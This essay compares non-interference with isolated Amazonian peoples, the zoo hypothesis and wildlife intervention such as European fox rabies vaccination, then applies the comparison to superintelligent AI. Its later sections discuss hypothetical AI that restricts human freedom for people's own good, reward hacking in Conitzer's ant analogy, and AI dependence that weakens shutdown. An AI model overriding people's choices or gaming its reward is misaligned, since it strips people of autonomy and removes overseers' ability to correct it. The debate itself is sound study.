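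The politician Richard Cobden, in *Nonintervention*, proposed a stricter rule that no foreign state could interfere by force in another's domestic affairs, "even to confer a benefit on it, without its own consent". It would be much harder to use as an excuse for empire, though it protects only peoples whom others recognise as a state.

### Why Brazil stopped seeking contact

Isolated peoples provide the best real test of non-interference, though only between parties unequal in power, immunity and information, not in intelligence.

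Survival International, a British organisation that campaigns for indigenous peoples, calls a people uncontacted if it generally avoids outsiders and has no continuing relationship with them. Such peoples usually know that the outside world exists. By this definition there are at least 196 groups in ten countries. Reuters' *Rare images of isolated Indigenous group in Brazil highlight threats* (2026) puts almost 95% of them in the Amazon, including 124 in Brazil. Other counts are much lower. Arizona State University's *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes* (2015) gives a figure of around 50 societies in South America with little or no contact. Much of the difference probably comes from how each count defines these groups and how much evidence it requires.

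For decades, Brazil's government sent teams to contact isolated groups. A reader of Malik's essay quotes Sydney Possuelo, who worked on some of these missions, as saying they aimed to share civilisation with anyone who wanted it. So many people died that FUNAI, the government's indigenous affairs agency, abandoned the approach. The Independent's *Forced contact with Amazon people would be 'genocide', tribe warns* dates the new no-contact policy to 1987 and adds that Brazil wrote indigenous land rights into its constitution.

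Under a no-contact policy, outsiders may not approach an isolated people unless the group seeks contact. In the Javari Valley, near the Peruvian border, FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, built control posts on the main rivers to keep outsiders out. Officials look for signs of isolated groups from the air, and in one case satellite images and flights revealed four large communal houses and fields of corn and bananas. The policy does interfere in one sense, since the state has to use force against loggers and miners who could otherwise reach these groups.

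### The dispute over controlled contact

*Protecting isolated tribes* (Walker and Hill, 2015), an editorial in *Science*, challenged this approach. The two anthropologists argued that isolated societies could not survive indefinitely and that contact would happen anyway, often through loggers, miners or drug smugglers, so governments should make contact first, with a plan. According to Arizona State University, where Hill works, they thought a team would need medical staff and cultural translators who could stay for at least a year, enough food and supplies, and a reliable way to monitor people's health.

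Hill also doubts that these peoples really want isolation, and told The Independent that no group stays isolated "because they think it's cool". He reports that people who have left isolation often say they had feared outsiders would kill or enslave them, and that after peaceful contact they value the medicine and the company.

FUNAI answered with an open letter in which 18 experts warned that "there is never absolute control in contact situations", as quoted by TIME. Even if a team quarantines its own members, it can't stop a frightened family from carrying an infection to relatives further away.

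Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy* accuses Walker and Hill of helping those who want to take indigenous land. It also objects that the contacts they chose as examples had killed many people. Its claim that outsiders' attempts at contact are "always fatal" is overstated, because none of the Puerto Barra Ache died when the missionaries who contacted them stayed to care for them. Survival also claims that isolated peoples thrive where others respect their land. That may be true, but it is hard to verify because nobody can visit them.

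Indigenous organisations objected too. Olímpio Guajajara, whose people share territory in north-eastern Brazil with isolated Awá groups, said the Guajajara would not allow controlled contact because it would be "another genocide". Disease had devastated the Guajajara after contact about a century earlier. A platform of Peruvian indigenous federations, quoted in Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?*, called it arrogant for outsiders to think they should have the final say on how indigenous people live.

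Forest Peoples Programme, another rights organisation, agrees with Walker and Hill that isolated peoples have little chance of surviving unless governments protect them much better. But it argues that Peru never really tried to leave them alone. In one reserve for isolated peoples, the government opened about a third of the land to gas extraction, and in January 2014 it approved 21 wells in addition to three already operating. A state that breaks its own rules might also use "controlled contact" to get at the gas.

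The two sides disagree largely because they compare controlled contact with different alternatives. Walker and Hill compare it with contact by loggers, while their critics compare it with leaving the group on land that a government actually protects. Suppose an unplanned contact would kill 40 members of a group and a planned one would kill eight. Planned contact would then save lives on average only if the chance of an unplanned one was above one in five, and guards who kept loggers out might bring the chance below that. This calculation counts only deaths, not whether the people wanted contact.

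Survival itself estimates that half the uncontacted groups could disappear within ten years if governments and companies do nothing, according to Tiền Phong's *Thước phim chưa từng có về bộ lạc bí ẩn*, a Vietnamese news report from January 2026. Logging threatens nearly 65% of the groups, mining about 40% and large-scale farming about 20%. These figures support urgent action, but not necessarily contact.

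A government able to manage controlled contact could also make it unnecessary by keeping outsiders away. Keeping doctors in a remote forest for years takes money, discipline and a willingness to resist companies that want the land, and so does guarding a border. A government that lacks these will probably fail at both, and a team that leaves early may do more harm than one that never came. The case for planned contact is therefore strongest when outsiders are about to reach a group anyway and a team is already available.

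### Is isolation paternalist?

Malik objects to no-contact policies for a different reason. He accepts that contact can cause terrible epidemics, but he thinks the Brazilian government is making a decision that belongs to the people concerned, and denying them modern medicine and education. He thinks the policy reflects a Romantic belief that each culture has a natural path and that change amounts to destruction. He has some evidence for this. Possuelo, the main architect of the policy, opposed even peaceful contact because he thought it destroyed native culture, and he compared protecting isolated peoples to protecting threatened animal species.

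Malik borrows a thought experiment from the political theorist Norman Geras, in which humans on a distant planet with far better technology than ours have discovered us. Should they leave us alone because contact might disrupt our way of life, or should they offer us what they know? Many people would want at least to hear about a cure for cancer, though they might also want some say in how the visitors arrived.

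Several readers replied to Malik that isolated peoples already have a say. Many live within a few days' walk of a settlement, and the policy keeps outsiders from going in but doesn't stop the people inside from coming out. The readers seem right on this point, because a policy that leaves people free to seek contact does not override their choice.

Malik still has a point about information. People who have never heard of vaccines can't decide to walk to a clinic for one. Their knowledge of outsiders may come mostly from armed loggers, which is a poor guide to what a doctor could offer. But sending a team to inform them would also mean deciding for them, and Malik himself thinks forced contact is as wrong as a blanket ban.

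Uncontacted people sometimes come out of isolation. On 17 November 2026 Survival released images of what it described as a meeting the day before between a government team and about 20 uncontacted Awá, who asked for food. Reuters could not verify the date or location of the images, and FUNAI described an interaction with a village. Popular Science's *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe reaches out for help in the Brazilian Amazon* reports that the visitors asked for yams and took them back into the forest. There are barely 300 Awá, and campaigners estimate that about a third of them remain completely isolated.

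FUNAI activated an emergency plan to reduce the risk of infection and said its policy was still not to seek contact. Survival thinks intruders on the Awá's land may have driven them to ask for food. If so, their asking was hardly a free choice to join the outside world. Refusing them food to preserve their isolation would have been paternalistic, but it would also be wrong to treat their request for yams as consent to much more.

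### Asking is already contact

Outsiders can't ask an isolated people what it wants without making contact, so they can't get permission before they take the risk. To explain the choice properly, they would have to describe measles, vaccines, land law and the plans of mining companies, probably in a language they don't speak. Learning that language could take months of contact. Forest Peoples Programme therefore calls it an illusion that outsiders could give an isolated people "full information" before the first contact.

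Outsiders can try to infer a people's wishes from its behaviour. The Sentinelese, who live on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, often shoot arrows at boats and helicopters. Simron Singh, a specialist on the region, takes this as a clear message that they don't want interference, according to Infobae's *Los pueblos más aislados del mundo* (2026). They have good reason to be wary, because in the nineteenth century British colonisers kidnapped several islanders, who caught diseases and died.

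Sapiens' *North Sentinel Island and the Right to Be Left Alone* warns against reading too much into such behaviour. Between the 1960s and 1990s, the Indian government sent expeditions with gifts, which the Sentinelese accepted. India stopped the visits because of the risk of an epidemic. No outsider knows what the islanders thought of the visits or why they believed the visits had ended.

An encounter in the Peruvian Amazon was even harder to interpret. Estrela (2026) reports in *Flechas envenenadas, caçadores de cabeça e macaco no café* that the conservationist Paul Rosolie saw a group of Mashco Piro come out of the forest, raise their hands and sing. A friend of Rosolie's offered them bananas. The next day an arrow went through the friend's body and nearly killed him. Different people may have fired it, the group may have changed its mind, or the visitors may have misunderstood the singing.

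Refusal is easier to convey than consent. Shooting at a boat makes it fairly clear that the boat should leave, but accepting a coconut doesn't show agreement to a clinic, a school or a missionary. One member of a group also can't consent for everyone else. A more capable society can therefore reasonably require much less evidence for staying away than for going in.

People who have left isolation can help outsiders guess what those still isolated would want. Some Ayoreo who left isolation in the forests of Paraguay travel to the capital to defend relatives still in the forest. Fiona Watson of Survival says that many Awá who first met outsiders in the 1970s have told her it would have been better to stay in the forest. Hill has heard the opposite from others. Both may be reporting accurately, because people's experiences of contact differ greatly, but neither report can include the views of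 those whom contact killed.

The law does not settle the matter either. The 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises a right to self-determination, which many take to include a right to be left alone. But the declaration grants autonomy in "internal and local affairs", and the Sapiens essay raises the question of whether an epidemic that could wipe out a people is only a local affair. People also have a right to health, which may sometimes require contact.

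Outsiders have to choose what to do without being able to ask the people affected. Forest Peoples Programme proposes that they protect the land, improve public health in the surrounding area, and train emergency teams to respond if a people seeks contact. This seems the best general policy, because it lets the people who would bear most of the risk decide whether to start contact. It can still fail a group that is dying of disease unseen by outsiders.

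Even a strict ban on contact works only if outsiders obey it. India bans anyone from coming within five kilometres of North Sentinel. The American missionary John Allen Chau went there illegally in 2018, and the islanders killed him. Police later arrested another American, the influencer Mykhailo Polyakov, accusing him of leaving a can of diet cola and a coconut for the islanders. If one country cannot keep every visitor away from a small island, there is reason to doubt that a galaxy of societies could enforce a similar ban.

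### The zoo hypothesis

Astronomers have a reason to ask whether more capable societies could be leaving us alone. The average rocky planet in our galaxy is about seven billion years old. Crawford (2026) explains in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* that if life is common and usually takes about as long to develop technology as it did on Earth, other technological societies should on average have a head start of 2.5 billion years. Yet people have found no sign of them. This is the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?"

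In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), Ball proposed that extraterrestrial life may be almost everywhere, but that the societies able to reach us have set Earth aside as a wilderness area or zoo. According to IFLScience's *The Laboratory Hypothesis*, he reasoned that the most advanced societies would eventually control the others, so only their policy matters, and that even humans set aside nature reserves and leave some isolated peoples alone. If the zoo were perfect, we would not know that we had keepers.

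Ball's comparison with isolated peoples is weaker than it looks, since these peoples generally know about the outside world. Loggers, missionaries and influencers also keep entering their reserves, even though the intruders all belong to one species and live under governments that forbid it.

A single society that broke the rule by arriving at Earth openly would end the concealment, whatever the others thought. Suppose each society independently has a 99% chance of keeping the rule. With 100 societies, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. With 1,000, it falls to about 1 in 23,000.

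The rule would also have to last a very long time. Crawford considers an optimistic case in which one technological society appears somewhere in the galaxy each year and survives for 1,000 years. About 1,000 would exist at any moment, but some ten billion would have existed over the galaxy's history. If they all could have reached Earth, there would be at least an even chance that none ever broke the rule only if each had no more than about a one in 14 billion chance of breaking it. This exaggerates the difficulty, because most would probably never have come near us, but even a tiny share of ten billion would be many societies.

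The monocultural fallacy is the mistake of assuming that very different societies would all behave alike. Stapledon anticipated it too. Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) quotes his remark that different races were apt to have "different policies for the galaxy". Earth's nearest neighbours also change as stars move with the galaxy's rotation, and every new neighbour would have to leave Earth alone too.

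Defenders answer that the societies might not decide independently, because the first to spread through the galaxy could impose a rule on all later ones. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) suggests that Earth may lie within the territory of a single society, in which case no general agreement would be needed. This greatly weakens the calculation above, but it requires one society to control a large region for a very long time. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) cites calculations that such control would break down on the scale of the whole galaxy.

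The keeper of a zoo would also have to interfere with trespassers, as FUNAI's guards do, to keep the society inside undisturbed. A correspondent named Jim, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024), points out that the keeper would have to tell other societies to stay out, and that shooting at their ships could start a war.

The astronomer Amri Wandel suggests that the keepers might need to hide for only a few hundred or a few thousand years if they were interested only in technological societies. That would make a common policy easier to maintain. However, it would not explain why nobody took over Earth during the billions of years before humans existed.

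### "Zoo or nothing"

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations*, conclude that the answer to Fermi's question is "the Zoo Hypothesis or nothing", where "nothing" means that technological societies are extremely rare or absent in our galaxy. They argue that if such societies were common, some would have reached us or left visible traces, unless they were deliberately hiding. Crawford (2026) leans towards the view that they are rare, because he doubts that many societies would all follow the same rules.

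Their two options may not be the only ones. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* notes that long-lived societies might expand too slowly to have arrived yet. Ball thought it likely that advanced societies know about us and don't care, though he observed that people dislike this answer. Crawford would reply that somebody should have wanted Earth by now. But Ball thought an Earthlike planet might be as useful to an advanced society as "an empty eggshell is to a bird".

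It is hard to test whether a much more capable society is hiding from us. *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (Nielsen, 2015) quotes Ball's prediction that we would never find such a society, because it doesn't want to be found and has the technology to prevent it. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (de Magalhães, 2015) suggests broadcasting an invitation to any watchers to reply. A reply would settle the question, but we would learn almost nothing from silence, since watchers who had decided not to interfere would presumably ignore the invitation.

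Crawford proposes a better test, which is to search the Moon's soil for microscopic fragments of unusual alloys. Any society that mined asteroids or built large structures in space would produce debris, and starlight would push the smallest specks out between the stars. Some could have drifted into the Solar System, even if their makers never came here and later societies tried to keep us isolated. Finding such fragments would show that someone had once travelled in space, but not whether anyone was hiding from us. If a thorough search found none, that would be some evidence for "nothing", though it is unclear how much debris to expect.

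We can't learn whether non-interference is right from the fact that we have detected no other societies. There may be none, or the nearest may be slow, distant or indifferent. If someone is hiding, they may be afraid of us or may want to study us undisturbed. In *Star Maker*, the Symbiotics hide from some worlds to protect those worlds' independence and from others to study them, and the inhabitants of both see nothing unusual in the sky. Ball writes that if someone could easily destroy us and hasn't, we must be worth more to them alive, or at least do little harm to their plans. Neither would show that they respect us. Even if every advanced society had agreed on non-interference for moral reasons, they could all be mistaken, just as many European governments in Mill's day were mistaken when they agreed that they were entitled to conquer other peoples.

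## When may the more capable party step in to help?

Paternalism means overriding or bypassing someone's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines it more narrowly, as interference against a person's will, justified by the claim that it will make them better off or protect them from harm. The secret telepathic help in *Star Maker* fits the first definition but hardly fits the second, because the people it helps never learn of it and so can't object.

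Soft paternalism allows interference only when someone has not really chosen what they are doing. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. A soft paternalist may grab him for long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger, but must let go if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist may keep holding him even then. The case for interfering, as Arneson (1998) puts it in *Paternalism*, is that if we can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. Opponents reply that permitting this does more harm than good in the long run, or that it violates a right to autonomy even when it does good. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope lists two further objections, that people are the best judges of their own interests and that they develop by making choices.

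### When the gap never closes

Parents often override their children's choices, but children grow up. A girl who screamed at the sight of a needle can judge at twenty whether her parents were right to have her vaccinated, and by then she makes her own medical decisions. If the gap in understanding is permanent, the less capable party never reaches that point, so it can't correct the helper's mistakes later and the help has no natural end.

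A permanent gap also weakens the difference between soft and hard paternalism. One sentence is enough to tell the man about the bridge, but a less capable party might never understand a danger, however long anyone explained it. It could then never make an informed choice, and a soft paternalist could interfere forever. One solution is to require less understanding for a choice to count as informed. Patients can consent to an operation if they know roughly what it might do to them, even if they could never follow the physiology.

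The claim that people judge their own interests best is also weaker when the other party is much more capable, though mainly on questions of how to achieve something. A vet knows far more about a cat's kidneys than the cat does. The cat still has better evidence of whether it is in pain, but it can't tell the vet much about it.

Isolated peoples lack information about vaccines but could understand it, so they are not an example of a permanent gap. Wild animals are a much better example, because a fox could never understand an explanation of rabies.

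### The case for helping wild animals

In *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature* (2013), the philosopher Oscar Horta argues that most wild animals have such bad lives that people should help them wherever they can do so safely. His argument starts with how few offspring survive. If a population stays the same size, each parent leaves on average one descendant that survives to replace it. Some fish lay millions of eggs. If a pair lays two million in its lifetime, only about two of the offspring reach adulthood.

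Most animals, including most fishes, amphibians, reptiles and invertebrates, have many offspring and invest little or nothing in their survival. Horta thinks the young typically starve or are eaten before they have enjoyed anything, and that these deaths are usually painful. He concludes that there is far more suffering than happiness in nature. He thinks people miss this because they picture healthy adult mammals when they think of wildlife.

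The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion about suffering also depends on how much the animals that die early can feel. An egg eaten on its first day presumably feels nothing, and how much a newly hatched fish or an insect feels is uncertain. Horta limits his claim to animals that can feel but doesn't estimate what share of the early deaths this includes. Even a small share would be an enormous number of animals, so his argument survives this objection, but the balance of suffering and happiness becomes much less certain.

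He compares the situation to a permanent humanitarian catastrophe. Most people would reject a policy of leaving other people to starve, so he thinks anyone who gives animals' interests real weight should reject it for animals too. He also thinks people can't claim to be staying out of nature, since they already change it through farming, fishing and mining. He sees the question as who should benefit from the changes.

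Horta thinks people should put most of their effort into learning how to help animals, and meanwhile give the help they already know how to give, such as vaccinating them, feeding them during a famine and rescuing them after accidents. He does not want people to redesign ecosystems now.

### Sovereign animals

Horta was answering *Zoopolis* (2011), in which Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka treat wild animals as members of sovereign communities with a right to their own territory. In their reply, *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (2013), they explain that sovereignty is a tool for protecting animals against invasion and displacement, not a reward for political organisation. Lions and gazelles don't have to cooperate to share an interest in keeping bulldozers off their grassland.

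People may help a community of wild animals, but only in ways that leave it able to run itself. They may stop a plague that threatens to wipe out an ecosystem, or repair damage that humans caused. They may also help a single animal in small ways out of compassion.

| What people might do | Donaldson and Kymlicka | Horta |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate animals against a deadly epidemic | Yes | Yes |
| Rescue one trapped animal | Yes | Yes |
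| Permanently supply a population with food and contraceptives | No, because this changes the food cycle it lives by | Yes, if it does no harm |
| End predation | No | Yes in principle, once people know how to do it safely |
| Stop building in wild habitats | Yes, at once | Unrealistic, and not clearly good for animals |

Horta objects that sovereignty is worth protecting only if it does the animals some good. *Zoopolis* itself accepts that domesticated animals can live well while depending on people, so he sees no reason why dependence should be bad for wild ones. He also thinks it makes no sense to try to restore a community's self-rule if its condition was never good. He says that if these communities are states, they are failed states. In his view, predators and their prey are no more a community than two armies at war. Many animals also live in no group that makes decisions.

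*Zoopolis* compares a life without danger to the life of a child whose parents allow no risks. Horta answers that parents would pull their children out of a river full of crocodiles, however much the children enjoyed swimming there.

Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that people could protect all prey only by turning nature into a zoo. To keep falcons from eating songbirds, they would have to confine the two separately and control how they move and breed. They also doubt that a high death rate justifies taking over a society. Some countries have almost a hundred times the murder rate of others, but nobody thinks Japan should therefore govern Honduras. Hondurans have an interest in living their own way as well as in being safe.

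The zoo argument is convincing against any plan to end predation by known means, but less so against providing food and contraceptives, which might not confine any animals. The comparison with Honduras works better for elephants than for fish, because most Hondurans live long enough to have a way of life and most young fish do not. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that many short-lived animals have little chance of flourishing, but say saving them would take away the freedom of others that do flourish. The dispute therefore depends a great deal on how many animals of each kind there are and how much each can feel.

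Donaldson and Kymlicka also disagree with Horta about what it means when an animal resists help. A stray dog may fight its rescuer, but Horta thinks it would accept the rescue if it understood what was happening. Donaldson and Kymlicka agree that people may rescue the dog, just as they may pull a drunk away from a cliff or vaccinate a frightened child. But they think such paternalism is justified because it is temporary and leaves the individual free afterwards, so this justification doesn't cover permanent management. They add that captive wild animals keep attacking their keepers and trying to escape even after long periods of human care, which is hard to explain as initial fear.

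### Vaccinating Europe's foxes

Vaccination is one form of help that both sides accept, and Europe has tried it on a huge scale. In the 1940s, rabies passed from domestic animals to red foxes and spread through much of central and western Europe within a few decades. Governments first tried to stop it by killing foxes. *The elimination of fox rabies from Europe* (Freuling, Hampson and colleagues, 2013) reports that this had little success, and that experts came to think it made matters worse by disrupting the foxes' social system and increasing contact between them.

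Experiments in the 1970s showed that foxes could become immune to rabies by swallowing a vaccine. Switzerland ran the first field trial in 1978, using chicken heads with a sachet of vaccine inside. Factories later made baits from fishmeal, and aircraft dropped them, usually every spring and autumn, at 20 to 25 baits per square kilometre. *Spatio-temporal Use of Oral Rabies Vaccines in Fox Rabies Elimination Programmes* (Müller, Schröder and colleagues, 2015) estimates that by 2014, thirty countries had distributed about 665 million baits over 2.5 million square kilometres. If each area is counted every time it was baited, the campaigns covered 33.25 million square kilometres. Freuling and colleagues assume that baits and delivery cost about €18 per square kilometre, which would put the total at about €600 million.

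It worked, but slowly. The median programme needed 17 campaigns to reduce rabies cases by 90% and 28 to eliminate the disease. Programmes that covered the whole affected area in every campaign finished much sooner than those with patchy coverage. *Zero Endemic Cases of Wildlife Rabies (Classical Rabies Virus, RABV)* reports that cases in the European Union fell from more than 1,500 in 2010 to eight in 2018.

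The governments were trying to protect people. *Prevention of human rabies* discusses the campaigns as part of that effort, and the earlier killing of foxes suggests that the animals' own welfare counted for little. The campaigns are therefore good evidence that people can carry out a large intervention in nature, but weaker evidence that they would do so for the animals' sake.

The foxes that escaped rabies presumably benefited, though the vaccine harmed a few foxes. It contained live, weakened virus, which can occasionally cause the disease. *Vaccine-induced rabies in a red fox in Poland*, by Smreczak, Orłowska and colleagues, describes such a case. The effects on other species and on people are harder to establish.

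In Switzerland, fox numbers rose about fourfold between 1984 and 1993, judging by the number hunters killed. Foxes carry a tapeworm that can cause alveolar echinococcosis in people, a deadly illness that resembles liver cancer. In *Human Alveolar Echinococcosis after Fox Population Increase, Switzerland* (2007), Schweiger, Ammann and colleagues found 60 new human cases in the eight years to 2000 and 96 in the next five. The yearly rate rose from 0.10 to 0.26 per 100,000 people. The illness usually develops unnoticed for 5 to 15 years, which fits a rise in fox numbers that began in about 1985.

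Hares may have suffered as well, though the evidence is weak. Serbia began vaccinating foxes in 2010, and in 2014 the spring count of hares in its Vojvodina region fell to 154,990, the lowest since at least 1978 and far below the average of about 252,000. Ponjiger, Ristić and colleagues (2019), in *The dynamics of red fox (Vulpes vulpes) and brown hare (Lepus europaeus)*, blame a growing number of foxes. But nobody had counted the foxes. Managers of hunting grounds said there were more of them, while the number that hunters shot stayed about the same. Hares have also been declining across most of Europe since the 1960s.

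Vaccination may not have caused the growth in fox numbers. *Prevalence of intestinal helminths of red foxes (Vulpes vulpes) in central Europe* attributes a fourfold increase in Poland mainly to the anti-rabies campaigns. Delcourt, Brochier and colleagues compared western European countries that had been through the epidemic with rabies-free areas, including the United Kingdom, and found that fox numbers had boomed in both. They conclude that vaccination was not the direct cause and point instead to human changes to the environment. Their comparison is better evidence than timing alone. But they also found that foxes became scarcer during the epidemic, so ending it probably contributed to the growth.

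If vaccination did increase the number of foxes, it changed how many hares and voles they ate and so altered a food cycle, which Donaldson and Kymlicka want helpers to avoid. Nobody could easily have known this in 1978. The increase would also be a problem for Horta's view, because sparing a fox from rabies is good for that fox, but a larger population may produce more cubs that starve. Counts of foxes and rabies cases can't show whether foxes suffered less overall.

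### When people are the ones in need of help

A superintelligent AI that wanted to help people might be in a similar position to people who want to help foxes. The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold argue that making such an AI safe could take away some of people's autonomy.

People want powerful AI to share their values, but Price and Vold argue that a machine that copied human behaviour would be dangerous, because people treat each other and other animals badly. The machine would have to be morally better than people are. Price and Vold see two difficulties with this. The first is telling the machine what to aim for when people are confused about their ideals and disagree about them. The second is that, if this succeeds, a machine with high moral standards and the power to act on them would probably stop people from doing things they now take for granted, such as favouring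 their own group over strangers.

Price and Vold admit that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as it was when people lost the freedom to keep slaves. But they worry that people might end up in "a well-curated moral zoo", with fences so well made that nobody notices them. They see a small version of this problem in a hospital system that uses AI to allocate resources. The system might be fairer and more efficient than the senior doctors, but the doctors would lose some of their discretion.

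A machine that stops an employer from smoking at home alone is being paternalistic, but one that stops the employer from discriminating protects job applicants, as laws already do. The two cases raise different objections, but hidden restrictions would be a problem in both, because people can't argue against a restriction they haven't noticed. When people banned slavery, they argued about it in public, and anyone could read the resulting law.

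Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is more willing to accept a powerful guardian. In August 2025, he proposed that developers give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even after it became more capable than they are. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He said he did not know how to build such instincts.

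At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that this was the wrong way to frame the problem and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who was briefly the interim head of OpenAI, preferred to aim for a cooperative relationship between people and AI.

Li's objection seems right about the kind of control a baby has. Its crying gets its mother out of bed, but she decides what it eats and when it sees a doctor. An AI that treated people this way would pay attention to their distress without giving them much say. Babies also grow up, and good parents prepare them to manage alone, whereas people might fall further behind an AI that kept improving. By Donaldson and Kymlicka's standard, a mother's paternalism is acceptable largely because it is temporary.

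Mothers also usually put their own children first. An AI that cared about one country's citizens as a mother cares about her children would have the tribal loyalty that worries Price and Vold.

Hinton could reply that he is mainly concerned with survival, and that an AI that cares too much is better than one that doesn't care at all. That is a fair answer if those are the only two choices. He could also say that a good mother wants her child to become independent. Developers would then have to build in that wish as well as the affection.

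### Conditions for helping, and what remains in dispute

Few people in these debates would defend sweeping help from a party that can't tell whether it is doing good. Horta takes the idea of small pilot projects from *Zoopolis* itself, and Donaldson and Kymlicka prefer help that is brief and leaves its recipients free. Four conditions fit both positions and would also answer some of Price and Vold's worries. The helper should start with a small trial, look for evidence that those it helps are better off, avoid changes it can't reverse, and make sure someone can stop the help if it goes wrong.

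The campaigns to vaccinate foxes met the first condition, because Switzerland tested the baits before governments dropped them across Europe. They met the second only for rabies, because the governments tracked the disease but didn't measure how the foxes fared otherwise.

The other two conditions differ, because a government can stop dropping vaccine baits tomorrow without restoring the previous situation. New foxes are born without immunity, and Freuling and colleagues report that rabies often returned where authorities cut budgets too early. Countries that border infected areas may have to keep vaccinating indefinitely. Nobody could quickly undo a rise in fox numbers or tapeworm infections either. Even when help that creates this kind of dependence is easy to stop, stopping it can do serious harm.

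The same could happen to people. Suppose an AI ran a country's hospitals for thirty years and would shut down whenever the government asked. If no doctor had diagnosed a patient in that time, the government might never dare to ask. If doctors had kept treating some patients, the government's power to shut the AI down would be more useful, even if the AI would have treated those patients better.

People who accept all four conditions can still disagree about when the help should end. Donaldson and Kymlicka would withdraw once a community could manage again, even though many of its members would still die young. Horta would continue as long as the help did more good than harm, possibly forever. They would also respond differently if animals refused help, for example by repeatedly trying to escape from a safe and well-stocked reserve. Donaldson and Kymlicka would take this as a reason to let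 the animals go, while Horta would first ask whether they would still want to leave if they knew what was outside.

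## Can the more capable party act by the other's own standards?

Horta's question about what animals would want if they knew more suggests that a helper could avoid imposing its own values by doing what those it helps would want. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that this can work when one party understands far more than the other.

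Conitzer is concerned with superintelligent AI, which would probably have options that people have never imagined. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so he uses an analogy in which ants have somehow got humans to serve them. He assumes that the humans obey, and asks whether the ants could give them any instructions that would turn out well by the ants' own standards, rather than by human ideas of what is good for ants.

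### Seven ways to serve ants

Conitzer describes seven arrangements in short imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. In the first, humans do only jobs that ants understand. They build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters, which protects the ants from dangers they know about. But these humans never develop science, so when a disease starts killing the ants, nobody knows what to do, and colonies collapse.

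The humans in the second memoir are free to act as they like, and they get deep satisfaction from killing an anteater near an ant colony. They therefore breed anteaters on vast farms, release them next to colonies and spear them, sometimes only after the anteaters have eaten many ants. The ants' new defenders can plan ahead, but the ants would be better off with no humans at all. AI researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Designers could often have foreseen the failure, but ants could neither foresee an anteater farm nor understand one afterwards.

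The third arrangement prevents such farms by letting humans study the world in their spare time but not change how they treat ants. So when they identify a fungus that is killing the colonies, they do nothing about it. Conitzer thinks an AI might behave the same way if people trained it to copy approved examples, or forbade it to act on theories they couldn't understand.

In the next case, humans may share what they have learned with ants but may not intervene. The ants keep control over what happens and benefit from news about food. But sometimes they can't escape a predator even when they know where it is, and nobody can explain infectious disease to them. Some researchers propose similarly restricting AI to answering questions.

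In the fifth memoir, humans may act on their theories as long as ants would recognise the action. Humans can steer an infected ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal, so the fungus spreads anyway. The rule prevents many unwelcome surprises, though perhaps not all. Conitzer points out that humans might steer ants towards anteaters to kill the anteaters at the last moment.

The sixth arrangement protects a fixed list of sacred things, such as the ant hill, and lets humans do anything else. The humans guard against new diseases, begin to deal with meteorites and volcanoes, and fill other planets with laboratories devoted to the ants' safety. The ants are safer than in any earlier memoir, but they can never settle on another planet if that would require a slightly different hill, even if they would have liked to. Conitzer also worries about devoting an entire universe to one species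 on one planet.

Finally, humans try to do what ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. A council studies the ants' behaviour and decides that some would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop quickly. Engineers then build the spaceships. This could give ants opportunities that a fixed list would rule out, but the ants have no real say because nobody can ask them.

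Rules that limit humans to actions ants understand would prevent a cure for the fungus, while rules that allow a cure would also allow actions ants can't check. The choice may be less stark than the memoirs suggest, because a more capable party can use means the other doesn't understand to achieve ends the other already has. Ants can't understand an antifungal, but they already do a great deal to keep their colonies alive. Vaccine baits protected the foxes that swallowed them from rabies, though the foxes understood nothing about the disease.

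The anteater farms show how this can go wrong. The humans aimed to kill anteaters, but killing anteaters mattered to the ants only because anteaters eat them. If the humans had aimed to reduce the number of ants eaten, the farms would have made no sense. Even then, the ants would need to think of every end that mattered to them, and they might miss some. Conitzer allows that people might accept some of these arrangements and give up the opportunities that the arrangements rule out.

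### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the fullest account of how a machine might do for people what the council tries to do for ants. The machine would act on people's extrapolated preferences, meaning what they would want if they knew and understood more.

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, because he would have chosen B if he had known. A friend who knew where the diamond was and handed him box A would not be helping him.

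The machine would work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Knowing more corrects mistakes like Fred's. Thinking faster helps someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would find a much simpler way with another week's thought. The wish to be a better person matters if Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says he wants to protect others, but he is acting out of hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. The machine would therefore not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Growing up together matters because people form many of their views together, so the machine would also have to predict how they would influence one another.

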